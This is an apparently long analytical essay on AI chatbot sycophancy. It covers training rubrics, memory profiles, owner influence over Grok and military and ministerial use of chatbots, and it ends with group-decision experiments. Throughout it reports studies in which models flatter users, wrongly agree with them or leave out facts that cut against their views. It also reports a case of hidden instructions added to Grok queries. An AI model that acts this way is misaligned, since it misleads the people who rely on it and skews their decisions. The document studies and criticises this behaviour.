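Changes in training are harder to see. A developer can have an AI model grade replies against a written rubric and train the chatbot to earn higher grades. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested this with 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value, and the one for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", although nobody had asked for agreement.

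The researchers then trained one small Llama model on each rubric and another on a rubric that rewarded the opposite value. Models trained to show the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposites. The gap went the same way for all 20 values, but it was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to encourage agreement. Randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

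The experiment concerned agreement with users, but a model could pick up its owner's opinions in the same way. Musk made his opinions clear in 2025, when Grok replied that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). An employee who read that and then wrote a rubric for truthfulness would know which answers Musk considers true. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has affected Grok.

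### How memory and custom instructions increase agreement

A user who doesn't own the company can still tailor a chatbot to herself. Many products store a memory profile, a summary of facts about the user from earlier conversations, and add it to new conversations. Custom instructions similarly add text that she writes.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect using two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, who averaged 90 queries each. The researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often replies were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations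 or memory profile.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than two weeks of conversation. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the reply may matter more than the information in the profile. They built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research because they could not test the memory features of commercial products directly.

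Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Grok 4, on 3,298 messages from invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect.

The increase shrank to 2.42 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding came between the profile and the message. On its own, that conversation lowered agreement by 1.45 points. But Jain and colleagues found that unrelated conversations made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, so long conversations don't have a consistent effect by themselves.

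The user's manner had a larger effect than the profile. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. An executive who writes "be decisive, don't second-guess me" in her custom instructions may be asking for more agreement than she realises.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a more direct form of mirroring. They scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on how well the models resisted drifting towards a user's preferences. GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 without personal information, 72.9 with passages from past conversations and 10.3 with a user profile. When they reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8 per cent of the replies switched to the other side. The scoring compared each reply with a general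 answer, so it may have penalised some useful tailoring.

This weakens the advice to ask neutral questions. An executive can type "is this price fair?" without revealing her view, but if her profile records that she has pushed for the merger for months, the model already has that information. Asking the model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped only partly. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information. Turning memory off is simpler. None of the three studies measured whether users' own views changed.

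### Agreement with the user and agreement with the owner

A sycophantic general chatbot agrees with whoever is asking. If a chair and a finance director disagree about a merger, it may back both of them, and they still disagree when they meet.

A chatbot that favours its owner can spread one person's view to everyone who uses it. Suppose the chair commissions an in-house assistant whose system prompt describes a merger as settled strategy. When the finance director asks about the risks, he gets the chair's case in a neutral voice, and he may not know who wrote the instructions. If the chatbot flattered him, he might recognise his own opinion in its answers, but he has no such clue when it repeats the chair's.

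Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, asked Grok and a GPT model about nearly 500 American election races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of them, while GPT leaned the other way. The researchers also found that some of the queries to Grok contained additional instructions that the user could not see.

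The result fits Musk's aims. He has tried to make Grok challenge what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. But Grok relied partly on conservative sources it found online, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. GPT's opposite leaning also shows that a chatbot can be partisan without an owner like Musk. Other chatbots may also favour their makers, since *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down their creators' controversies.

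### Whether Grok influenced Musk

The praise was public, and X users had asked for it. It does not show that Musk relied on Grok for advice or changed his mind because of it. He disowned the replies and called himself fat in the same statement. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 he wrote that "Grok is a straight shooter", but he was replying to Google's chief executive, who had praised his own product. Musk also has commercial reasons to vouch for Grok whether or not he consults it.

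Showing that Grok has influenced Musk's beliefs would require his private conversations with it and a record of what he believed before and after them. No such record is public. If he uses Grok privately with memory switched on, the experiments on profiles suggest that its answers could lean towards his views, as they would towards any other user's.

The public record shows Musk influencing Grok more than Grok influencing Musk. When Grok's answer about political violence displeased him, he promised to change Grok. Most leaders can only ignore a chatbot that disagrees with them, or argue until it agrees. The chair with an in-house assistant could have it changed. If the assistant warned her staff that the merger price was too high, she could call the warning a fault and have the engineers correct it.

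## Military commanders and government ministers

Unlike Musk, most generals and ministers use chatbots that they do not control. A few have publicly described what they ask these chatbots. Researchers have begun to test whether models adjust foreign policy advice to suit the user, but most writing about AI sycophancy in the armed forces is argument rather than empirical research.

### What leaders have said they use chatbots for

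Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used AI tools, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) dates the interview to 3 August 2025 and quotes his example questions: what have others done, and "should we think the complete opposite?" The Ukrainian news agency UNN, citing The Guardian, reports that he named ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat and said his colleagues also used AI. After critics objected, his spokesman said no sensitive information went into the tools and the prime minister asked about "general considerations".

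These questions are fairly safe because what other countries have done does not depend on Kristersson's opinion, and asking about the complete opposite invites objections. But he was summarising his habits for a journalist and did not publish any conversations. If he described his plan before asking whether to do the opposite, he would also have told the chatbot what he wanted.

In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately", according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He said his command regularly used AI to predict what supplies and support it would need. He also mentioned weekly reports and hoped that AI would help with prediction in intelligence work. He had been "asking and trying to build models to help all of us" with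 personal decisions that affect the organisation and its readiness. *US general uses ChatGPT to make military decisions* (Minion, 2025) quotes him telling Business Insider that he wanted to make decisions "at the right time to give me the advantage".

Minion's headline goes further than those remarks. "Chat" is slang for any chatbot, and Taylor named no product to DefenseScoop. Blaze Media reported that he used AI for daily work and command, but not on the battlefield. The Eighth Army's office later told Blaze Media in a statement that he was helping the Army explore how AI "can strengthen decision-making". Taylor therefore seems to have consulted a chatbot about how to make decisions, and there is no public evidence that he asked one where to send his troops.

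Later evidence is more about the number of users than about named leaders. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) reports a claim by the Pentagon's chief technology officer that users of commercial AI tools on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The June figure is about 43 per cent of the department's workforce. The uses described in the article are mostly paperwork, such as staff evaluations and medal citations.

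AI is also moving closer to operations. In May 2026 the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to put their models on its classified networks. One aim was to "augment warfighter decision-making", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also mentions plans to add Grok to the department's networks. None of this shows how often commanders ask AI for advice. Researchers have surveyed business executives about this, but there appears to be no comparable survey of generals or ministers.

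### Kwik's argument about "digital yes-men"

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) describes what could go wrong when an armed force uses a sycophantic model to choose targets or plan operations. Jonathan Kwik is a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in the Netherlands. His article, published in *Global Policy*, is theoretical.

In his account, military systems become sycophantic through human ratings, as other chatbots do, and through their training text, in which people tend to affirm one another and avoid confrontation. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* gives his example of an officer who wants to hear that there are no civilians at a target. The assistant tells the officer there are none, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

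Kwik expects a sycophantic assistant to aggravate commanders' existing biases in the short term. An officer who expects a building to be empty may already discount a report of a light in the window, and an assistant that agrees with him gives him another reason to do so. In the long term, Kwik expects the organisation to trust its AI too much, which could happen if units get used to answers they like and stop checking them.

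His first remedies are to train the model on conversations in which someone challenges a wrong assumption, and to penalise it for agreeing when agreement is inaccurate. Developers can only apply the penalty when they know the right answer. They can check whether a past report mentioned a family in a building, but they can't know in advance whether an enemy will withdraw, so this kind of training may help least with forecasts.

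Kwik argues that design can never remove sycophancy completely, so armed forces must also train their users. Officers would learn about the risk and how to avoid language that triggers agreement. Awareness alone may do little, since the warnings that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably reduce a chatbot's influence. Changing the wording of prompts looks more promising, because it changes what the model receives. Phrasing a prompt as a question or a statement makes a difference, and the literature review in *SWAY* (2026) also cites controlled experiments in which writing in the first person made models more sycophantic. Kwik also proposes tools and procedures to limit the damage when a model is still sycophantic.

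### The PLA Daily on "AI sycophancy"

A year later, China's main military newspaper, PLA Daily, made a similar argument. Its article of 9 June 2026 described models that endorse blatant errors to please users as a "severe threat" to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as it relies more on automated systems, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

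Like Kwik, the article attributes sycophancy to training methods and human feedback. A commander who relies on a sycophantic model ends up in an "information cocoon", receiving only information that fits his prejudices. The model then distorts assessments and ignores alternatives to validate the choice he has already made. According to the article, this makes miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely as the armed forces bring generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. Liu's report mentions no incident or experiment to support the warning.

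According to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces, and prints nothing without institutional authorisation. The PLA Daily article therefore carries more weight than a columnist's opinion, but it is not doctrine or an order, and it does not show what officers privately believe. In April the newspaper had published a commentary urging the PLA to adopt AI faster (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*).

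Lim, a professor of international relations, points out that officers who have watched the leadership purge their superiors have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. AI systems that learn from these officers' reports will repeat the exaggeration, even if the systems are frank with their users. Systems that rely on sensors are much less exposed to this problem. Lim searched about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or party control, published between 2018 and mid-2026. He found many on bad data and some on false reporting, but none that connected political pressure on officers with the data that military AI would use. He notes that the newspaper may be unable to print such a connection.

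### How the wording of a question can decide which reports a commander sees

Suppose a brigade's staff has 25 reports on whether the enemy is preparing to withdraw. Ten of them, such as sightings of artillery moving to the rear, suggest that it is. The other fifteen, such as sightings of new trenches and ammunition deliveries, suggest that it is staying. The commander's morning briefing has room for five reports, and a staff officer asks an AI assistant to choose them.

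An officer might ask an AI assistant to pick five key reports from a set in which 40 per cent suggest that the enemy is preparing to withdraw and the rest suggest that it is staying. If he types "Is the enemy preparing to withdraw or to stay?", an even-handed assistant would pick two reports that suggest withdrawal and three that suggest staying. If he types "The commander thinks the enemy is preparing to withdraw. What are the key reports?", a sycophantic assistant might pick four that suggest withdrawal and one that doesn't. The commander would then see that 80 per cent of the selected reports support his view, and he might thin out his defences in front of an enemy that has just dug in and received more ammunition.

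Every report in the second briefing is genuine, so checking each one would reveal no mistake. Selecting true facts in this way also misled users in Chandra and colleagues' model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list forms of sycophancy other than open agreement, and several could appear in the same briefing. The assistant might match the commander's certainty by changing "possible preparations" to "preparations". It might also use balanced language that still guides him towards the conclusion he prefers.

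The officer may influence the answer unintentionally by repeating what the commander said the night before. The assistant then returns that opinion with reports attached. The officer could ask how many reports support the commander's opinion, how many contradict it, and which ones the assistant left out. Annett and Giordano, quoted in Small Wars Journal, argue that AI systems on US military networks already determine "which data are viable and valuable", so omissions are a practical concern.

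### Tests of whether models adjust their advice

No published experiment appears to have tested this with real intelligence reports. The closest evidence comes from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4.1 to write 450 dilemmas about American policy. A fifth of them were on diplomacy, including the use of force, nuclear policy and economic sanctions. GPT-4.1 also wrote a short news item for each dilemma, with evidence for both the left-leaning and the right-leaning position.

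Thirteen models then commented on each item. They received either the item alone or the item with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from the user, or both. Three models, two of them among the thirteen tested, judged the replies. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of bias across all policy areas.

| What the model knew about the user | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one position as the only defensible one |
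|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political group | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

A stated opinion tripled the share of replies that left out one side's case. On diplomacy alone, the thirteen models' average rate rose from about 14 per cent with no information about the user to about 23 per cent when given only the user's political group. An AI adviser that has been told a minister's party may therefore slant its advice before she gives an opinion.

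On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), Llama 3.3's replies to right-leaning and left-leaning opinions were 10.3 points apart, while Qwen3-32B's were 1.1 points apart. Kimi K2.5's replies moved against the user's opinion, with a gap of 5.2 points, but closely followed the user's political group. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5's replies still moved 6.9 points to the right. A conservative minister who had begun to doubt a hard line could therefore receive advice tailored to conservatives in general.

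The test covers political commentary in single exchanges, and none of the models was among the strongest of late 2026. Human ratings of 100 replies correlated moderately (0.63) with the judges' scores. The results are good evidence that a user's opinion affects which facts a model includes when it discusses the use of force. They are weaker evidence that it affects a model's answer to a question of fact, such as whether an enemy is withdrawing.

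Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, varied the instructions instead of the user's opinion. They ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They ran each version ten times and gave more aggressive actions higher scores. The average score was 6.37 with the standard instructions. It fell to 4.61 when they told the model to think about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking its adversaries, and to 2.76 when they told it to think about de-escalation.

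Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because users can easily control escalation. But if adding fewer than 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a hawkish commander's words might make it more aggressive. They did not test this. Their model was following an instruction, whereas a sycophantic model would respond to an opinion the user mentioned in passing.

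Ministers may also get overconfident advice when they haven't stated a view. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how models can claim more about cause and effect than the evidence supports when asked for policy proposals, because the request signals that the user expects a plan. A minister who asks "How should we cut youth unemployment?" might receive a confident list of measures, while asking "What does the evidence show about training schemes?" makes it easier for the model to express doubt.

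### Staff procedure, rival agencies and logged queries

A commander's staff normally works through a plan before he approves it, so others have a chance to notice mistakes. Current AI tools also leave the staff plenty to do. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long US Army wargame in May 2025 that used an AI system called Donovan. It guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, and it could not reason about geography. Wilcox and Pfaff also argue that planning is valuable in itself, so an army that hands key parts of it to AI loses some of the benefit.

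This protection depends on officers who are willing to object. In *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke argues that senior officers now have a "yes man" on call at all hours. One senior leader told him that people become less honest with you as you rise in rank. Burke also cites an Army War College study that found the Army's senior leaders tend to be less willing than the general population to seek out other viewpoints. He offers no data on how chatbots have affected officers' judgement.

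Human review may also fail for reasons other than deference. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, can weaken users' ability to operate them responsibly. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should consider how well people and AI work together as well as how reliable the model is. By that standard, a model that scores well in tests could still be a poor adviser to a commander who argues with it until it agrees.

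A rival agency can help if it collects its own evidence and does not know what the commander hopes to hear. In the withdrawal example, an agency with its own satellite images might report the new trenches however the staff officer worded his question. A different AI model is a weaker check. The Pentagon made agreements with eight companies, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, and these could let a staff put the same question to several models. But a second model may favour the same leaning, as every model in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison did. No published study appears to have tested either check in a military or government setting.

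Query logs could let an inspector see how a leader worded a question and what the model left out. Burke notes that conversations on US government systems are not private and that the public can request access to correspondence on them. There appears to be no published audit of such logs for sycophancy. But logging might make leaders less frank. Burke advises officers not to tell GenAI.mil anything they would not want to read in The New York Times, and a commander who follows that advice may leave out his doubts about his own plan.

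## What happens when the whole group consults such advisers

Colleagues who do not share a leader's mistake can correct it, even if a chatbot has encouraged it. Some psychological studies from decades before chatbots suggest that discussion strengthens an error the group shares. No published experiment appears to have given every member of a group an agreeable chatbot and recorded what the group decided. The available evidence comes from like-minded groups without chatbots, from calculations, and from groups that worked with a neutral or critical AI model.

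### Like-minded groups become more extreme

In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969), Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then in small groups that talked until they agreed on a rating, and then alone again. The students began fairly favourable to de Gaulle and unfavourable to Americans, and discussion made both attitudes more extreme. Their private ratings shifted as well as the group's, which suggests that they had changed their minds and were not just being polite.

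Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found the same effect with political issues and adults. They divided 63 Colorado citizens into small groups, each made up of people from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group became more alike, while the views of the two cities moved further apart.

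Group polarization also occurs in decisions with real consequences. Hastie and Sunstein's article *Polarization*, from Chicago Booth, reports that American juries tend to award far higher punitive damages than the median juror favoured before discussion. In many areas of law, knowing who appointed the other two judges on a three-judge panel helps predict how a judge will vote. Even experienced professionals therefore seem to be influenced by their colleagues.

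A group's average can rise without everyone becoming more extreme. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed early experiments and found that the shifts occurred mainly in groups with a majority on one side of the scale and a minority on the other. They proposed that much of the effect comes from the minority moving to the majority's side. Suppose that five executives rate the merger 8, 8, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, where 5 is neutral. If the finance director moves from 3 to 6 and nobody else changes, the average rises from 6.6 to 7.2 because the group's only opponent of the merger now mildly favors it.

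### How discussion hardens a shared view

One explanation for group polarization is that members draw on a one-sided pool of arguments. If most members favour a merger, most of the arguments they know will support it. Each member hears some she had not thought of and moves further in the direction she already leaned.

An agreeable chatbot can make the group's pool of arguments larger and more one-sided. Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that its supporting arguments may have little effect on the executive who asked for them, because she already knew most of them. But those arguments may be new to her colleagues. Objections may not reach the meeting at all, since one form of sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues list is omission, in which a model leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable.

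The other common explanation is social comparison. People like to be at least as committed as their colleagues to whatever the group values, so they adjust when they learn where the others stand. An executive who privately rates the merger 7 may think of herself as bold, then raise her rating when she finds that everyone else rates it 8.

Chatbots can contribute to this by making members sound surer than they were, for example by matching a confident user's certainty. If five executives each arrive at a meeting a little surer than they were the night before, each meets four colleagues who seem to have no doubts. This can happen even if the chatbots changed no one's position.

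More discussion does not always produce more extreme opinions. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a polarizing group with AI agents and found that some rules of behaviour increased discussion without making the group's opinions more extreme. They recommend using such simulations to refine explanations before testing them on people, so this is weak evidence about human groups.

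### What research on echo chambers supports and disputes

In an echo chamber, people mostly hear their own views repeated. Sunstein (2009), a legal scholar, argues that if a group cuts itself off, its members can dismiss what outsiders say, and then nothing interrupts polarization as they keep talking. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which echo chambers form even among people who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive.

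A recent Google DeepMind experiment, described below, supports the basic effect. Researchers measured how far people's views on a policy were from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. In groups whose members all started on the same side, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39.

It is more doubtful that discussion usually has this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin organises Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public receive balanced material on an issue and discuss it in small groups. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 of these polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. It found no routine or strong polarization, and only a faint tendency towards moderation. Members' views also became very slightly more alike.

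Some of Fishkin's groups changed their views a great deal. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one exercise, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many of these Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and the discussions included evidence on both points.

Sunstein (2000) attributes the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's groups to their setting, where participants receive claims of fact and value on each side. The Colorado groups had only their own members' views to draw on. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the effect of discussion depends on who is in the group and what they have read.

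Five executives who favour a merger and have each read a supportive reply from a chatbot resemble the Colorado groups more than Fishkin's. But they have more documents than the Colorado groups did, so they may think they are more like Fishkin's. A company could copy Fishkin's method by giving all five the same briefing, with the case for and against the merger, before anyone consults a chatbot.

### Groupthink and the evidence for it

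Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink from case studies of government decisions, including the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He thought the risk was greatest in a close-knit group that had cut itself off from outside advice. The risk also rose if the leader stated a preference early, the group had no set procedure for weighing options, and its members came from similar backgrounds. Outside pressure added to it, especially if members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

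The evidence for Janis's account is mixed. He chose his cases knowing how they had ended, so he could have found groupthink in failures because he was looking for it there. In laboratory tests, groups whose leader pushes for a preferred solution tend to discuss fewer alternatives, but closeness between members has had inconsistent effects, and some close-knit groups argue freely. Janis's conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a prediction that a group will fail.

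Private chatbots could affect two of these conditions. A chatbot might reduce a group's isolation by bringing in facts that no member knew. But an agreeable one mostly returns the member's own opinion, so she may wrongly believe she has consulted an outsider. An agreeable chatbot could also help spread the leader's preference. If the chair has told everyone that she favours the merger, her colleagues may mention this in their questions, and all five chatbots will then start from her opinion.

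### Five executives with five selective chatbots

The calculation below extends the single-executive example, based on Chandra and colleagues' model, to a group. It is not from any of the studies. It keeps the bad plan and the selective chatbot, which picked one of two facts each round and took a trusting executive from 50 to 99 per cent sure in about 40 rounds.

Now suppose that all five executives favour the plan and each asks her own chatbot about it every evening. The chatbots look at different facts. Every morning the executives exchange what they have learned, and each treats her colleagues' reports as impartial. On the logarithmic scale, where 99 per cent certainty is 4.6, the average movement per round is:

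5 × 0.114 = +0.57

4.6 / 0.57 = about 8 rounds

The group becomes almost certain of a bad plan in 8 rounds instead of 40. Each morning there is a 75 per cent chance that at least three of the five reports favour the plan, whereas with honest chatbots it would be 32 per cent.

Sharing also speeds up learning from good evidence, so it is not the problem in itself. Five executives with honest chatbots would become 99 per cent sure that the plan was bad after about 11 rounds, compared with 57 for one executive alone. If the executives in the first group asked their chatbots for both facts instead of one, they would have ten facts to share each morning and would reach the right conclusion in about 6 rounds.

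The chatbots might also find the same fact. This is plausible if the executives use the same product, ask similar questions and receive answers based on the same web pages. Suppose that each executive starts at 50 per cent and all five bring an identical favourable fact to the meeting. If they recognise it as one fact, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. If they count it five times, the result is:

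odds = 1.5^5 = 7.6

probability = 7.6 / (7.6 + 1) = 88 per cent

The gap between 60 and 88 per cent comes entirely from counting the same fact repeatedly. If the chatbots were selecting favourable facts, the fact would justify only about 57 per cent. A group can check for repeated counting by asking where each report came from before adding it up, so that five summaries of one consultant's forecast count as one forecast.

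Real groups would probably move more slowly than this, because people usually trust a colleague's evidence less than their own and rarely share everything they know. Like the single-executive version, the calculation leaves out evidence from outside the chatbots.

### When flattery keeps a group divided

If members begin with different leanings, the same chatbots can push them apart. The finance director's chatbot searches as hard for objections as the chair's does for support. If the two never share what they find, and each keeps stating the same opinion, the chair is won over to the bad plan in about 40 rounds, as before, while the finance director becomes 99 per cent sure that it is bad after about 17. He is convinced sooner because objections to a bad plan are easier to find.

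The outcome changes if the members share their findings and trust one another. The table shows what happens when a group of five shares every report about a bad plan and the members keep telling their chatbots their original opinions.

| Members for the plan | Members against | Average movement per round | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | +0.57 | 99% sure the plan is good after about 8 rounds |
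| 4 | 1 | +0.18 | 99% sure the plan is good after about 26 rounds |
| 3 | 2 | −0.21 | 99% sure the plan is bad after about 22 rounds |

One member with the opposite view slows the mistake a good deal, and two are enough to reverse it, even though their chatbots flatter them too. A selective chatbot withholds evidence from its user, but a colleague who disagrees may receive some of that evidence. Disagreement can therefore protect a group against sycophancy, as long as members listen to one another.

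Flattery could also make group members less willing to listen to each other. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the more sycophantic chatbot left the two sides' choices as far apart as before but made each side more confident. Two colleagues who disagree might therefore find it harder to compromise.

Groups can become more united internally while moving further apart from each other, as they did in Colorado. A company's managers might all favour a merger while its independent directors doubt it. If each side consults its chatbots and then meets separately, both sides may become more united, and the board meeting may become more hostile.

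In this example, the outcome depends mainly on whether members lean the same way before they consult a chatbot and whether they exchange and trust what they find. Members' initial leanings are easy to record. A single click was enough in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where the two sides' final choices differed significantly in 29 of the 30 tasks among people who had no chat. Executives could click a button before the first discussion. If all five click the same one, somebody needs to look for objections deliberately.

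### Groups that received one-sided briefings

The hidden profile task, a laboratory task in psychology, resembles a meeting of people with selective advisers. Each member of a group receives a different set of facts. Every set makes an inferior option look best, and the group can identify the best option only by combining the facts.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 1,475 Americans in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. The full set of facts gave Eldoron a score of 6 (favourable facts minus unfavourable ones), Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. Each member's sheet listed only some of these facts, and on it Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2.

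Some groups had no help. Others saw a message encouraging everyone to share information, or had either a sixth person or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o had no facts about the cities and no opinion on them. It posted every 90 seconds, drew in quiet members and kept track of the pros and cons.

| Help | Every member added a new fact | The shared facts favoured Eldoron | The group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
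| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups that used GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help. But their decisions were no better, and the differences in the last two columns are not statistically significant. Many groups had enough facts to see that Eldoron was best and still chose another city. Groups seemed to give more weight to facts about Myloria, the city members had favoured from the start, than to facts about Eldoron.

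This study is the most direct evidence on whether a group corrects a shared mistake that began with one-sided information. Only about a quarter of the groups corrected theirs. The researchers made the sheets one-sided on purpose, whereas agreeable chatbots would make information one-sided by selecting what each member wanted to read. Leaders also know one another and have more than ten minutes to talk, so they may do better. But the result suggests that getting everyone to speak is not enough if members have already settled on a favourite.

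### A neutral chatbot before the meeting

An adviser can also help a member prepare without supporting her view. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes), federal funding for public broadcasting, and police use of live facial recognition.

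Before the discussion, one set of participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, ask what they knew and what they were assuming, and explore how an opponent might reason. Another set answered similar questions in writing, and a third watched an unrelated video.

Gemma, the language model that had run the chatbot conversations, then scored the group discussions for qualities such as justifying claims and respecting counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. Gemma's scores may be biased towards a style it had encouraged in the conversations, but the researchers checked them against human judgement on 108 messages and against another model, and found good agreement.

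Chatbot users also reconsidered earlier. Before the discussion, 30.1 per cent of them had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0 per cent of the writers and 17.4 per cent of the video watchers. By the end, the total change was almost the same in all three sets. The chatbot therefore does not seem to have steered people towards a particular view, but it may have made them more willing to listen to one another.

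The improvement came from groups that contained disagreement, where it was 0.38 standard deviations. In the 88 groups whose members all started on the same side, the chatbot made no detectable difference to the quality of the discussion, and views became more extreme with or without it. Most of these groups discussed public broadcasting, so the finding rests largely on one topic. Still, neutral questions may not be enough to help a one-sided group, such as five executives who all favour a merger.

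Even people who wrote down their reflections alone, without a chatbot, had slightly more extreme views before the discussion than those who had watched the video. Li and colleagues stress that they designed their chatbot to be neutral and that ordinary commercial products work differently. They did not test an agreeable version, so their results do not show how much the neutrality mattered.

### A chatbot that supports the junior member

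Speaking up is harder for a member with little power. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied this with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four. In each group, three members played seniors, who were told to protect the company's stability, and one played a junior, who was told to make a bold choice. The groups decided whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. The seniors could also decide whether the junior received a bonus.

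Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a gentle question or counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this. The table shows the juniors' average ratings out of 7.

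| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Juniors were happier when the model raised objections of its own. One said it made them feel less like the only person who stood out. The secret channel made juniors less happy, because they watched the seniors pass over their ideas and could not defend them. One senior said of the model, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

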